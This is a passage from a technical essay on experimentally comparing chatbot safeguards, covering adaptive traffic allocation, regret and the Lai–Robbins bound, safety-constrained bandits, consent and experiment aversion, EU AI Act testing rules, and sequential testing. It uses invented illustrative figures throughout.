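If the traffic split between two safeguards is fixed, a change that affects both equally, such as a rise in attacks, doesn't bias the comparison. Under adaptive allocation it can, because one safeguard may receive a larger share of its traffic during the rise than the other does.

Suppose two safeguards are equally good, and the harm rate under both falls from 60 per 10,000 requests in the first month to 20 in the second. The operator receives 10,000 requests each month. It splits them evenly in the first month, then sends 90% to safeguard A in the second because A came out ahead by chance.

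| Invented figures | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 30 harms in 5,000 requests | 30 harms in 5,000 requests |
| Second month | 18 harms in 9,000 requests | 2 harms in 1,000 requests |
| Total | 34 per 10,000 | 53 per 10,000 |

On these totals, Thompson sampling would estimate about a 97% chance that A is safer and send it even more traffic. *Best of Three Worlds* (2024) describes a marketing trial that went wrong in this way. After the eighth day, the algorithm sent most traffic to one of two messages. By day 14, the overall averages and the day-by-day comparisons conflicted, and too few people had seen the other message for a clear test.

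Several variants of Thompson sampling are designed to be less sensitive to such changes. *Odds-Ratio Thompson Sampling to Control for Time-Varying Effect* (2020) changes the statistical model, and *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* (2022) allocates traffic based on which option is likely to be best over the whole period. These approaches are reasonable if the gap between safeguards' harm rates is steadier than the rates are. *Best of Three Worlds* found a similar pattern in marketing.

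If the gap itself changes, for example because attackers learn to defeat the more widely used safeguard, the operator has to keep exploring and discard old evidence. Russo and colleagues suggest using only recent observations, or reducing the weight of old ones at each step. Both methods adapt slowly when harms are rare. Under an even split, the chat app needs its last 20,000 requests, or two months of traffic, to include about 40 blocked and 30 reviewed harms, so it could not reliably detect a change that lasted only a few weeks.

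### Keeping the data usable

The operator can limit the damage by setting a minimum assignment probability, so that no safeguard still under comparison loses all its traffic. It can also record each request's assignment probability and use these probabilities to reweight the outcomes, as in off-policy evaluation.

In the drift example, reweighting gives 30/0.5 + 18/0.9 = 80 harms for A and 30/0.5 + 2/0.1 = 80 for B. Both rates are 40 per 10,000, so the false difference disappears.

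Inverse-probability weighting also removes the bias that Nie and colleagues describe, but standard confidence intervals are still unreliable. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a trial that splits traffic evenly at first, then sends 90% to the leading option. An option's weighted estimate is precise if it leads, because it then gets plenty of data, but varies widely if it trails, because the estimate then rests on a few heavily weighted cases. The estimate's overall distribution mixes these two possibilities, so extreme errors are more common than a standard interval allows for.

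Their repair starts with the doubly robust score for each request and takes a weighted average:

*Q̂* = Σₜ *h*ₜ*Γ̂*ₜ / Σₜ *h*ₜ

where *Γ̂*ₜ is the score for request *t* and *h*ₜ is its extra weight. In the simplest version, *h*ₜ is proportional to the square root of the assignment probability. A case with a 10% probability then counts √5 ≈ 2.2 times as much as one with a 50% probability, instead of 5 times as much. This stabilises the estimate's variance, and standard intervals become approximately correct in large samples. A second version reduces the influence of unlikely assignments further and gave narrower intervals in the simulations. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) extends this kind of guarantee to algorithms that use context.

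These methods need real assignment probabilities, which is a strong reason to prefer Thompson sampling to LinUCB. Given the same data and context, LinUCB always makes the same choice, so the chosen safeguard has a probability of 1 and the rest have 0. An operator using LinUCB should therefore assign some requests at random. With Thompson sampling, the operator can estimate the assignment probability by repeating the draws many times, and should store that estimate after applying the minimum.

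Hadad and colleagues' theory allows the minimum to fall towards zero as the trial continues, but operators studying rare harms should keep it higher. In some of their simulations of 100,000 cases, the worst option received only about 50. Fifty blocked chat requests would lead to 0.2 harms on average, so the operator would learn almost nothing from them. With a constant minimum of 10%, the chat app would block 1,000 requests a month. These would lead to about four harms, compared with about three if the app had reviewed the requests instead.

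The reweighted intervals are valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. An operator that wants to check results continuously can use a confidence sequence, a wider interval that remains valid whenever the trial stops.

Methods for estimating a fixed safeguard's harm rate don't show whether adaptive allocation itself prevented harm compared with the baseline. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a simulator to the collected data, runs the whole algorithm in it, and includes the simulator's own uncertainty in the result. This approach could work for block and review if the simulator captures delays and users' reactions.

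### When a fixed split is better

An even split of traffic is close to optimal for finding out which of two safeguards is safer. *Open Problem* (2023) explains that for two normally distributed outcomes with known variability, the best rule fixes the shares in advance, in proportion to each outcome's standard deviation. In the chat app, this rule would send 54% of traffic to block, the more harmful safeguard, because its results vary more. Compared with an even split, that would save about half a percent of the 110,000 requests. For yes-or-no outcomes such as harm, the ideal shares depend on the unknown rates, but *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) finds that an even split is optimal or close to it. *Box Thirding* (2026) reports that for any adaptive method, equal sampling does better in at least one case.

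Moving traffic to the apparent winner slows the comparison. If the chat app held its split at 88% review and 12% block, the trial would need about 290,000 requests over 29 months, compared with 110,000 over 11 months under an even split. About 35,000 requests would go to block instead of 55,000, so the slower trial would cause about 20 fewer extra harms if review is safer. But few operators could keep the same model in place for 29 months.

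A fixed split is also better when harms take a long time to appear, when conditions change quickly, or when a regulator or another team will need reliable estimates for both safeguards. Adaptive allocation is more useful when outcomes arrive quickly and one option is much worse than the others, since the algorithm can then move people away from it early.

Adapting the traffic split can also help identify the best of many candidates. *Box Thirding* describes sequential halving, which tests all remaining options equally in each round, then drops the worse half. With eight safeguards and 240,000 requests, the operator could use 80,000 in each of three rounds. Each safeguard would get 10,000 requests in the first round, the four survivors 20,000 each in the second, and the last two 40,000 each in the third. The two finalists would end up with 70,000 requests each, compared with 30,000 under an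 even split. The risk of dropping the best safeguard is greatest in the first round, when each safeguard has the least data. With 10,000 requests each, a safeguard with a harm rate of 30 per 10,000 has roughly a one-in-eight chance of showing no fewer harms than one with a rate of 40 per 10,000.

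## What does it cost to learn by acting?

However an operator splits its traffic, it can compare two safeguards on live users only by giving some of them the worse one. Regret measures the harm that results. Over *T* requests, it is

*R*(*T*) = Σₜ [*h*(*a*ₜ, *x*ₜ) − minₐ *h*(*a*, *x*ₜ)]

where *x*ₜ is the context of request *t*, *a*ₜ is the safeguard it received, and *h*(*a*, *x*) is the true harm rate of safeguard *a* in context *x*. Each request adds the gap between the harm rate of the safeguard it received and the lowest rate available in that context. In the chat app from the two-setting example, a reviewed request adds nothing, and a blocked one adds 40 − 30 = 10 per 10,000, or a thousandth of a harm.

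An operator can't calculate its regret while a trial is running, because it doesn't know the true rates. But before the trial, it can use the formula to calculate what the regret would be under rates it considers plausible.

### The price of the chat-app trial

The fixed trial of block against review needs about 55,000 requests in each arm. On average, the blocked requests lead to 220 harms and the reviewed ones to 165, a total of 385. Reviewing all 110,000 would have led to 330, so the regret is 55 harms. If the operator then chooses review over block, it prevents 1,000 harms in every million later requests.

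Regret compares the trial with a choice that the operator did not yet know was right. For an operator deciding whether to run the trial, it makes more sense to compare it with what they would do otherwise.

| Without the trial, the operator would have (invented figures) | Harms in 110,000 requests | Extra harms caused by the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed every request | 330 | 55 |
| Kept the current mixture, 90% review | 341 | 44 |
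| Blocked every request | 440 | −55 |

If blocking was the baseline, the trial prevents 55 harms compared with leaving things alone, because half of the users move to a safer option and the rest keep their existing safeguard.

The new safeguard might have been the worse one. Suppose the operator blocks everything today and believes that review would cause either 10 fewer or 10 more harms per 10,000 requests, with *p* the probability that it would cause fewer. The expected extra harm during the trial is 55(1 − *p*) − 55*p* = 55 − 110*p*. The trial has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, so it should prevent 0.8 × 1,000 × *p* = 800*p* harms over the next million requests. The expected benefit exceeds the expected harm if *p* is above 55/910, or about 6%.

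But this app would take more than eight years to receive a million requests. If the operator replaces the model after a year and the result no longer applies, only 120,000 requests benefit, and *p* must be above about 27%.

### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

There is a limit to how much clever allocation can reduce regret. In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound on regret for any method whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of *T*, whatever the true rates are. This condition rules out methods that do well only by luck, such as always choosing review, which has no regret in the chat app but would do badly wherever block is safer.

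For two safeguards with harm rates *p* (the worse) and *q* (the better), such a method must eventually use the worse one at least about

*n* ≈ ln *T* / KL(*p*, *q*), where KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

times. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly outcomes from one rate become distinguishable from outcomes from another. If block were really as safe as review, the chance that *n* blocked requests would nevertheless show a harm rate of 40 per 10,000 is roughly *e*^(−*n*·KL). Abandoning block by mistake could cost harm in proportion to *T*, so the learner has to bring that chance down to about 1/*T*. This takes ln *T*/KL blocked requests.

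In the chat app, KL is 0.004 ln(4/3) + 0.996 ln(0.996/0.997), or about 0.000151. Over a million requests, ln *T* is 13.8, which implies roughly 91,000 uses of block and 91 extra harms.

The fixed trial's 55 extra harms seem to fall below the bound. This is possible because the bound is asymptotic, so it describes growth as *T* becomes very large and isn't a strict minimum at a million requests. For example, with a difference of only 1 per 10,000, the formula gives 8.4 million uses of the worse safeguard in a million requests. The fixed trial also has a one-in-five chance of missing the difference. If the operator goes back to blocking whenever the result is not statistically significant, it should expect another 0.2 × 890 = 178 extra harms over the remaining 890,000 requests, for a total of 233.

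The operator could instead adopt whichever safeguard had fewer harms, even if the difference is not significant. It would then choose wrongly only about once in 400 trials, because review still has fewer harms in most of the inconclusive results. This rule is better for choosing between two safeguards that cost about the same to run, while the significance test is better for publishing a claim.

| Chat requests (invented figures) | Extra harms implied by Lai–Robbins | Extra harms from a fixed trial, then the apparent winner |
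|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 91 | 57 |
| 10 million | 107 | 80 |
| 100 million | 122 | about 300 |

The fixed trial loses its advantage at very large scale because its one-in-400 error rate never improves, so its expected loss grows in proportion to traffic. A method that keeps occasionally exploring can correct its mistakes. For a product the size of this chat app, the simpler fixed trial is good enough.

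### Settling on the worse safeguard

An operator that explores very little to avoid regret can end up with far more of it. Suppose the chat app's operator has blocked requests for years and knows that the harm rate under blocking is 40 per 10,000. The operator tries review and plans to continue as long as the observed harm rate under review is no higher than 40 per 10,000.

One harm in the first 249 requests is enough to end the experiment, because 1/249 is just above 40 per 10,000. The chance of this is 1 − 0.997²⁴⁹, or 53%, even though review is the safer option. Unlucky runs later on raise the chance that the operator abandons review to about 75%. The operator then never finds out that this was a mistake, and 1,000 extra harms occur per million requests.

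*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) points to a problem in pricing that researchers call incomplete learning. A seller who always charges the price that currently looks best can get stuck at an "uninformative price", where sales match the seller's mistaken expectations and give no reason to try another price.

The remedy is to commit to collecting a minimum amount of evidence before judging. If the operator had committed to reviewing 10,000 requests first, the chance of wrongly rejecting review would have been about 3%. If review had turned out to be worse than blocking by 10 harms per 10,000 requests, this commitment would have led to 10 more harms than blocking those requests.

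### When ordinary variety does the exploring

Deliberate exploration is sometimes almost unnecessary. If requests vary enough, even a greedy learner keeps using both safeguards, because each looks best for some requests. Bastani and colleagues prove that this variation can be sufficient, assuming that requests arrive independently from a fixed distribution and that each outcome is a weighted sum of the context's features plus noise. They extend the result to models for yes-or-no outcomes.

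Their central condition is covariate diversity. For every vector *u*, it requires

λ_min( E[*XX*ᵀ · 1{*X*ᵀ*u* ≥ 0}] ) ≥ λ₀ > 0

where *X* is the list of features and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix. A greedy learner divides requests between two safeguards according to the sign of *X*ᵀ*u*, where *u* is the difference between their estimated weights. The condition guarantees that, wherever the dividing line falls, each side receives a constant share of requests and those requests vary in every feature. Both sets of weights then converge to the truth, and regret grows only with ln *T*, which is the best possible rate. The main term of the bound contains 1/λ₀², so halving the diversity quadruples it.

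The two-setting example does not meet this condition because its only features are two indicators, (1, 0) for the chat app and (0, 1) for the help desk. If early results favor review in both products, every request goes to review and the operator learns nothing more about block. The same can happen whenever the model includes a constant term for a safeguard's general level of harm, because one safeguard can then look worse for every request. The standard examples that satisfy the condition, such as features spread symmetrically around zero, exclude such a term. Most safeguards have a general level of harm, so an operator should not count on variety alone.

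With more than two options, or without covariate diversity, greedy learning still sometimes succeeds. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts without exploration, tests whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and switches to a standard bandit algorithm if they are not. They also cite a study in which a greedy method had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. That is good evidence that standard methods often explore too much, but it doesn't show how often greedy learning fails when harms are rare.

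### Who bears the cost

Regret is a sum, so it doesn't show who is harmed. During the eleven-month chat trial, a user whose requests are assigned to block faces an extra risk of 1 in 1,000 on each one. The benefit goes to whoever uses the app afterwards, and some of the people in the trial will have left by then. The people who bear the risk and the people who benefit overlap even less if the operator tests in a small market and applies what it learns in a large one.

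Regret also treats harms as interchangeable. A trial with a 1% chance of causing 5,500 harms has the same expected regret as one that is certain to cause 55. If the harm is a death, or the release of instructions for a weapon, preventing later harms does not undo it. An operator therefore needs limits on exposure as well as low expected regret.

Medical researchers deal with part of this problem through equipoise, which means that experts are uncertain which treatment is better. Under equipoise, nobody in the trial receives an option known to be inferior. A trial comparing block with review would meet this condition at the start. After 10,000 requests in each arm, however, the example's data give an 88% chance that review is safer, and the fixed trial still has nine months to run. People can reasonably disagree about whether the remaining doubt is enough for equipoise.

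Equipoise also restricts what an operator can compare. If people already know that a safeguard works, the operator cannot withhold it from half of its users to measure its effect precisely. It can test an addition instead, as the Koko trial did with its extra conversation about crisis services.

People may prefer one option even when experts don't know which works better. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, give the example of a trial that compared removing the whole breast with removing only the tumour. Even with no evidence that one operation was more effective, many patients could have had good reasons to prefer one set of side effects. Similarly, a chat user might prefer an immediate refusal to having a moderator read a private conversation. Such preferences are a strong reason to ask people before enrolling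 them.

*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that users in A/B tests on social media do not give consent and are rarely aware of the test. It describes the risk as usually minimal, since most tests compare messages or formats, but recommends consent, or an explanation afterwards, for sensitive topics. Tests of safeguards against serious harm are closer to tests on sensitive topics.

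Requiring consent can also make a trial less informative. Volunteers are not a random sample, and people trying to misuse a chatbot are unlikely to sign up, so the trial could miss many of the users the safeguard is meant to stop.

### Why people object to experiments

The best-known dispute concerns Facebook's emotional-contagion study, published in 2014. Facebook varied how many positive and negative posts users saw to see whether this affected their mood. Critics objected that users had not meaningfully agreed to an experiment on their emotions. But Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw without asking them, and few people had complained about that.

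Meyer and colleagues tested whether people judge experiments more harshly than the policies they compare. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, each person read about someone who imposed policy A on everyone, imposed policy B on everyone, or ran a randomised comparison of the two. None of the descriptions said whether the people affected would be asked for consent.

In one scenario, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow safety precautions. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, participants rated printing the precautions on doctors' badges 3.93, putting them on posters 4.35, and running an experiment to compare the two 2.74. In a scenario about the design of autonomous vehicles, 11.5% and 19.0% objected to the individual policies, and 28.0% to the experiment. The difference was not significant for policies on basic income.

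In the four experiments where the researchers classified comments, 18% of participants who read about an experiment complained that nobody had been asked or told. Fewer than 1% made this complaint about a policy imposed on everyone. In a 2019 presentation with the same title, Meyer argued that organisations able to randomise often have an ethical obligation to do so, to learn the effects of what they already impose. The chat app example supports this view, since an operator that blocks everyone without a trial causes 1,000 avoidable harms per million requests, also without anyone's consent.

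Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) criticize this finding in *Experimentation Aversion*, arguing that people may object to an experiment simply because they dislike one of the policies in it. If 30% of diners cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts, 60% will object to a random choice between a dairy dessert and a peanut one. The right comparison is therefore between each person's view of the experiment and their view of the policy they like less.

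Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios in this way and found average ratings of 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less-liked policies. Each original participant had rated only one policy, so the researchers had to pair participants statistically, using a correlation estimated from 99 new respondents. Their explanation fits the vehicle scenario well. If nobody had objected to both policies, 30.5% would have objected to at least one, slightly more than the 28.0% who objected to the experiment.

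It does not fit the hospital scenario, or the one in which a doctor chose between two unnamed blood-pressure drugs. Dietvorst and colleagues think those two scenarios were flawed for other reasons. For example, only the description of the hospital experiment made clear that the director had two potentially life-saving measures and was withholding one from each patient. They also say people objected to the Facebook study because of what it did to users, not because it randomised them.

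*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) replies that people can object to an experiment while approving of both options. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) reports that Mazar and colleagues reproduced this effect when they repeated an original study, but got mixed results in six modified versions and concluded that it does not generalise. Bas and colleagues consider that conclusion premature because the modified versions changed several things at once.

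The effect seems real in some scenarios and weak or absent in others. The most useful lesson for an operator is to check that each safeguard would be acceptable if everyone received it. This removes one common reason for objecting, but it doesn't replace consent when the possible harm is serious.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes consent compulsory for some live tests. Article 60 allows companies to test high-risk AI systems on real people outside a regulatory sandbox, which is a test programme that authorities supervise. Its main conditions are:

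- The national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products, must approve a written plan. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may proceed, unless national law requires explicit authorisation.
- The test may last six months. The company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- Participants must give informed consent. They may withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and ask the company to delete their personal data.
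- Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's decisions.
- After a serious incident, the company must report it and reduce the risk immediately, or else suspend or end the test.
- The company is liable under existing law for any damage the test causes.

Under Article 61's consent rules, people must receive clear information before taking part. It must cover the test's purpose, conditions and expected duration, any inconvenience, their right to refuse or leave, and how to have a decision reversed. The company must date and document the consent and give each participant a copy. Law enforcement tests are exempt when asking for consent would make the test impossible. In that case, the test must not negatively affect participants, and the company must delete their data afterwards.

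These rules originally covered the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended Article 60 to AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. It also added Article 60a, under which member states may allow tests of AI in products covered by Section B, such as vehicles and aircraft. National rules for those tests must require consent, but Article 60a omits the condition that decisions be reversible. The Omnibus left Article 61 and the conditions listed above unchanged. The wider testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

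These articles don't cover most trials of chatbot safeguards. An ordinary chat app or help desk is usually not a high-risk system, and Article 60 concerns tests run before a system goes on the market or into service. An operator comparing safeguards in a product that people already use therefore doesn't need consent under Article 61, although data-protection law and other rules may still apply.

If the articles did apply to the chat app, the eleven-month trial would need the six-month extension, and the version that kept 88% of traffic on review for 29 months would be illegal. The operator would also have to show that it could reverse the system's decisions. It could lift a mistaken block but not take back a harmful answer that a user had already acted on.

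## How can safety limits hold during the learning?

Regret is a total over the whole trial, so a trial with low regret can still do a lot of harm in its first week or to one group of users. An operator can set a safety limit to prevent this. Researchers have studied four main kinds of limit.

| What the operator limits | Formula |
|---|---|
| Total expected harm, relative to the baseline | Σₛ≤ₜ *h*(*a*ₛ, *x*ₛ) ≤ (1 + α)*h*₀*t*, after every request *t* |
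| Expected harm of each request | *h*(*a*ₜ, *x*ₜ) ≤ *c*, for every request *t* |
| Harm that actually occurs | P(*C*ₜ ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, for every request *t* |
| Harm under a newly adopted policy | P(harm rate of the adopted policy ≤ *c*) ≥ 1 − δ |

Here *h*(*a*ₜ, *x*ₜ) is the expected harm from applying safeguard *a*ₜ in context *x*ₜ, *h*₀ is the baseline's harm rate, and *C*ₜ is the harm that follows from request *t*. The operator chooses the allowance α, the caps *c* and τ, and the tolerated chance of failure δ.

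### Staying close to the baseline

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new web pages but can't afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. Their method, Conservative UCB, adds a safety check to an optimistic bandit algorithm. Restated for harm, it works as follows:

1. The bandit algorithm proposes a safeguard for the next request.
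2. For each safeguard other than the baseline, the operator calculates the highest harm rate that the data still allow.
3. The operator adds up these worst plausible rates, and the baseline's known rate, over every request so far and the proposed one.
4. If the total is no more than (1 + α)*h*₀*t*, the operator applies the proposed safeguard. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

The budget is the gap between the allowed total and the worst plausible total. Using the baseline always increases the budget, so the operator can return to exploring later.

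A simpler method is to use the baseline until the budget covers all later exploration, then explore freely. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies regret by a factor that grows as α shrinks. Conservative UCB only adds a term of order *KL*/(αμ₀), where *K* is the number of alternatives, μ₀ is the baseline's average reward, and *L* grows very slowly with the length of the trial. Halving the allowance α doubles this term, and in the worst case no method can do much better.

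The original limit applies to rewards, but an operator has to apply the percentage to harms instead. If the help desk in the two-setting example counted each harmless request as a reward and allowed a 10% loss, it would permit about 1,000 harms per 10,000 requests.

### The help desk under a 10% limit

Suppose the help desk blocks every risky request, and its operator knows that this leads to 5 harms per 10,000. The operator allows 10% more harm, or 5.5 per 10,000, and assumes that review could lead to as many as 20.

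Each blocked request then adds 0.5 per 10,000 to the budget, and each reviewed request could use up 14.5, so the operator has to block 29 requests before it can review one. Equivalently, if *q* is the share of requests that go to review, the limit requires 5(1 − *q*) + 20*q* ≤ 5.5, so *q* can be at most 1/30.

| Invented figures | Even split | One request in 30 to review |
|---|---|---|
| Requests needed | 226,000 | 2.1 million |
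| Requests sent to review | 113,000 | 71,000 |
| Extra harms, if review's true rate is 8 | 34 | 21 |
| Duration at 10,000 requests a month | Almost 2 years | Almost 18 years |

The limit prevents 13 harms but makes the trial 16 years longer, which in practice rules the trial out. Not running the trial may well be the right decision at the help desk, where block already works well. An even split would require the operator to accept up to 150% more harm than under block.

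A better estimate of the worst case would help more than a better algorithm. If earlier tests had shown that review leads to no more than 10 harms per 10,000 requests, the trial could send one request in ten to review and would need about 750,000 requests in total. Conservative UCB lowers its worst-case estimate as data arrive, but slowly. At one request in 30, the help desk reviews about 333 requests a month. Even if none of them led to harm, the estimate would take nine months to fall to 10 per 10,000.

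### Limiting the risk of each request

A limit on total harm lets an operator build up unused allowance and then use it all at once. After blocking everything for ten months, the help desk could review about 3,400 requests in a row, and those users might face four times the usual risk. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) instead limits the expected harm in every round.

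Suppose the operator sends each help-desk request to review with probability *x*. The expected harm is 5 + *bx* per 10,000, where *b* is unknown but no more than 15, and the cap is 5.5. The method of Amani and colleagues, Safe-LUCB, has two phases:

1. Choose settings at random from those that are safe for every possible *b*. Here that means *x* ≤ 0.5/15, or 1/30 again.
2. Estimate *b* with a confidence interval, and allow only the settings that are safe for every value in the interval. Among these, choose the one that could plausibly have the best results. If the top of the interval falls to 5, for example, *x* can rise to 1/10.

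The method therefore uses pessimistic estimates of safety and optimistic estimates of performance. Its regret relative to the best safe setting grows roughly with √*T* if that setting is inside the limit by a known margin. If the best safe setting lies exactly on the limit, the regret bound grows with *T*^(2/3), because a cautious estimate of what is safe tends to exclude that setting.

The operator can apply the cap to a user's expected harm before or after the random draw. Before the draw, every user faces the same expected harm of at most 5.5 per 10,000, but afterwards the user sent to review may face 20 per 10,000. An operator that applies the cap after the draw can therefore never review a request, so it never learns whether its worst-case assumption was right.

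Safeguards with adjustable settings, such as a filter's threshold, avoid this problem because a small step away from a safe setting also gives information about larger steps. In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2019) start from one option known to be safe and combine it with exploratory ones to expand the safe set.

### Limiting harm as it occurs

Two options can have the same expected harm while one of them occasionally does far more damage. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, therefore limit the harm that actually occurs. Their main example is choosing a drug dose, where a larger dose raises both the average toxicity and its variability. A dose *a* is safe if

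*g*(*a*) · (*m* + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

where *g*(*a*) is the strength of the dose from 0 to 1, *m* is the patient's expected toxicity at full strength, and κ bounds the size of the random variation. The algorithm replaces *m* with its highest plausible value.

As an invented example, let *m* = 6, κ = 2 and τ = 10. A limit on expected toxicity would allow the full dose, since 6 is below 10. But if the variation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, about 2.3% of patients would exceed 10. With δ = 1%, the term in brackets is about 12.1, so the rule allows at most 83% of the full dose. Only about 0.1% of patients would then exceed 10. The rule is stricter than necessary here because it also has to cover other distributions.

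In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the method broke the limit in 0.02% of rounds, while an older method that limited only expected harm broke it in 13% to 24%. Dragazis and Pacchiano acknowledge that the comparison favors the new method, because the older one is not designed to control individual outcomes.

For block and review, requiring no harm with probability at least 1 − δ is the same as capping the expected harm rate at δ, because a request either leads to harm or doesn't. A limit on probability is more useful when harms vary in size, as when an agent might delete a few customer records or many.

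An operator could also limit the running total of actual harms. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies this kind of limit to rewards, assuming that the baseline's reward is constant. Rare harms instead occur irregularly. Even one harm in the first 1,818 requests would break a limit of 5.5 harms per 10,000 requests, and there is about a 60% chance of this even if the system blocks everything. The operator would need to add an initial allowance of several harms to the limit.

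### Testing a policy before adopting it

Another approach is to keep the current policy until a new one passes a demanding test. Thomas and colleagues proposed a general framework for this in 2019, which they called Seldonian. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied it to training language models:

1. Split the data into a training set and a test set.
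2. Train a candidate on the first set to be as helpful as possible, under a harm limit stricter than the real one, so that it is likely to pass the test.
3. Run the candidate on the test set and calculate an upper bound on its expected harm.
4. Adopt the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise report "No Solution Found", in which case the operator can keep the existing model.

The upper bound is *Ȳ* + *t* · *s*/√*m*, where *Ȳ* is the average harm in *m* test cases, *s* is its standard deviation, and *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution. If the bound is valid, the chance of adopting a model that exceeds the limit is at most δ.

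Chittepu and colleagues set δ to 10% and ran the method 30 times on a small model, and no run produced an unsafe one. This is consistent with the guarantee, but every candidate passed the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged the method's answers less harmful than an earlier method's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

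Both the training and the test used a second model to score harm, so the guarantee covers those scores rather than harm to people. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts stay the same after release, but attackers have good reason to change theirs.

The *t* formula is also unsafe for rare yes-or-no harms. Suppose the help desk tests a safeguard on 1,000 requests and observes no harm. The average and standard deviation are both zero, so the upper bound is zero and the safeguard passes. A safeguard with a true harm rate of 20 per 10,000 has a 13.5% chance of passing this way, even if the operator set δ to 5%.

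An exact bound for yes-or-no outcomes avoids the error. With a limit of 5.5 per 10,000, any safeguard would need at least about 5,450 test requests to pass, and one with a true rate of 4 per 10,000 would need more than 130,000 to have an 80% chance of passing. Chittepu and colleagues also offer Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any bounded measure of harm but requires tens of millions of requests here.

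### Releasing a safeguard gradually

Offline tests and worst-case assumptions don't protect users if the new safeguard has a serious bug that appears only in live use. Software companies therefore release changes in stages. In the first stage, a canary test, a small random group of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. If the new version does worse, the company withdraws it.

| Share of help-desk requests sent to review (invented) | Reviewed in a month | Expected harms at 8 per 10,000 | At 20 per 10,000 | At 500 per 10,000 |
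|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.8 | 2 | 50 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4 | 10 | 250 |

The first stage would probably reveal a disastrous bug after a few harms, whereas the same bug would cause about 250 harms in a month if the operator switched immediately to an even split. But the first stage could not distinguish a rate of 20 from a rate of 8, so an operator that moves from 1% to 50% because "nothing went wrong" has ruled out only the worst failures.

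*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents an algorithm that sets the size of each stage using the averages and variances of earlier outcomes. It releases as fast as it can while making it unlikely that the trial exhausts its risk budget. In a simplified version, suppose review could lead to as many as 500 harms per 10,000 requests. An allowance of five expected harms then covers 100 requests. If none of those leads to harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate falls to about 300 per 10,000, and the same allowance covers 167 requests in the next stage.

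The traffic split changes over time, as it does with a bandit algorithm, so the operator should compare the two safeguards within each stage before combining the results.

### Checking the results as they arrive

An operator that wants to stop a harmful trial early has to check the results repeatedly, which makes ordinary tests invalid. Suppose two safeguards are equally good and the operator checks ten times at equal intervals, stopping if a 5% test finds a difference. It will stop by mistake in about 19% of trials. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, call ordinary *p*-values and confidence intervals "wholly unreliable" when people make decisions in this way, and propose always-valid *p*-values. *A New Framework for Online Testing of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect* (2020) gives the definition:

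P(*p*_T ≤ *s*) ≤ *s*, for every *s* between 0 and 1 and every stopping time *T*

when there is no real difference. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 5% however often the operator checks.

One way to achieve this is to track how much better the data fit a range of possible differences than they fit no difference. *Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general formula for this mixture likelihood ratio. A version for harm counts is simple. With an even split between two equally safe safeguards, each harm is equally likely to occur under either one. If *k* of *n* harms occurred under review, the ratio is

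Λ = 2ⁿ · *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!

when every possible share of harms under review gets equal weight. The operator stops if Λ reaches 20. If the safeguards are equally safe, Λ behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair game. The gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how long the game lasts.

If review at the help desk led to 20 harms per 10,000, the operator would typically stop after about 25 harms, 20 of them under review. That would take two months and cause about 15 extra harms. The fixed trial would run for almost two years and cause 170 extra harms.

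If review's rate were 8, roughly 200 harms would occur before the operator could stop, compared with the 147 it expects in the fixed trial. This increase is reasonable because the operator could end a bad trial much sooner.

Companies already use such tests in canary releases. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that a method with automatic stopping has caught bugs and slowdowns at Netflix. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops methods for counts of events such as errors. Software errors are usually much more common than serious harms, and logs record them immediately. If a harm takes a month to appear, a stopping rule reacts at least a month late.

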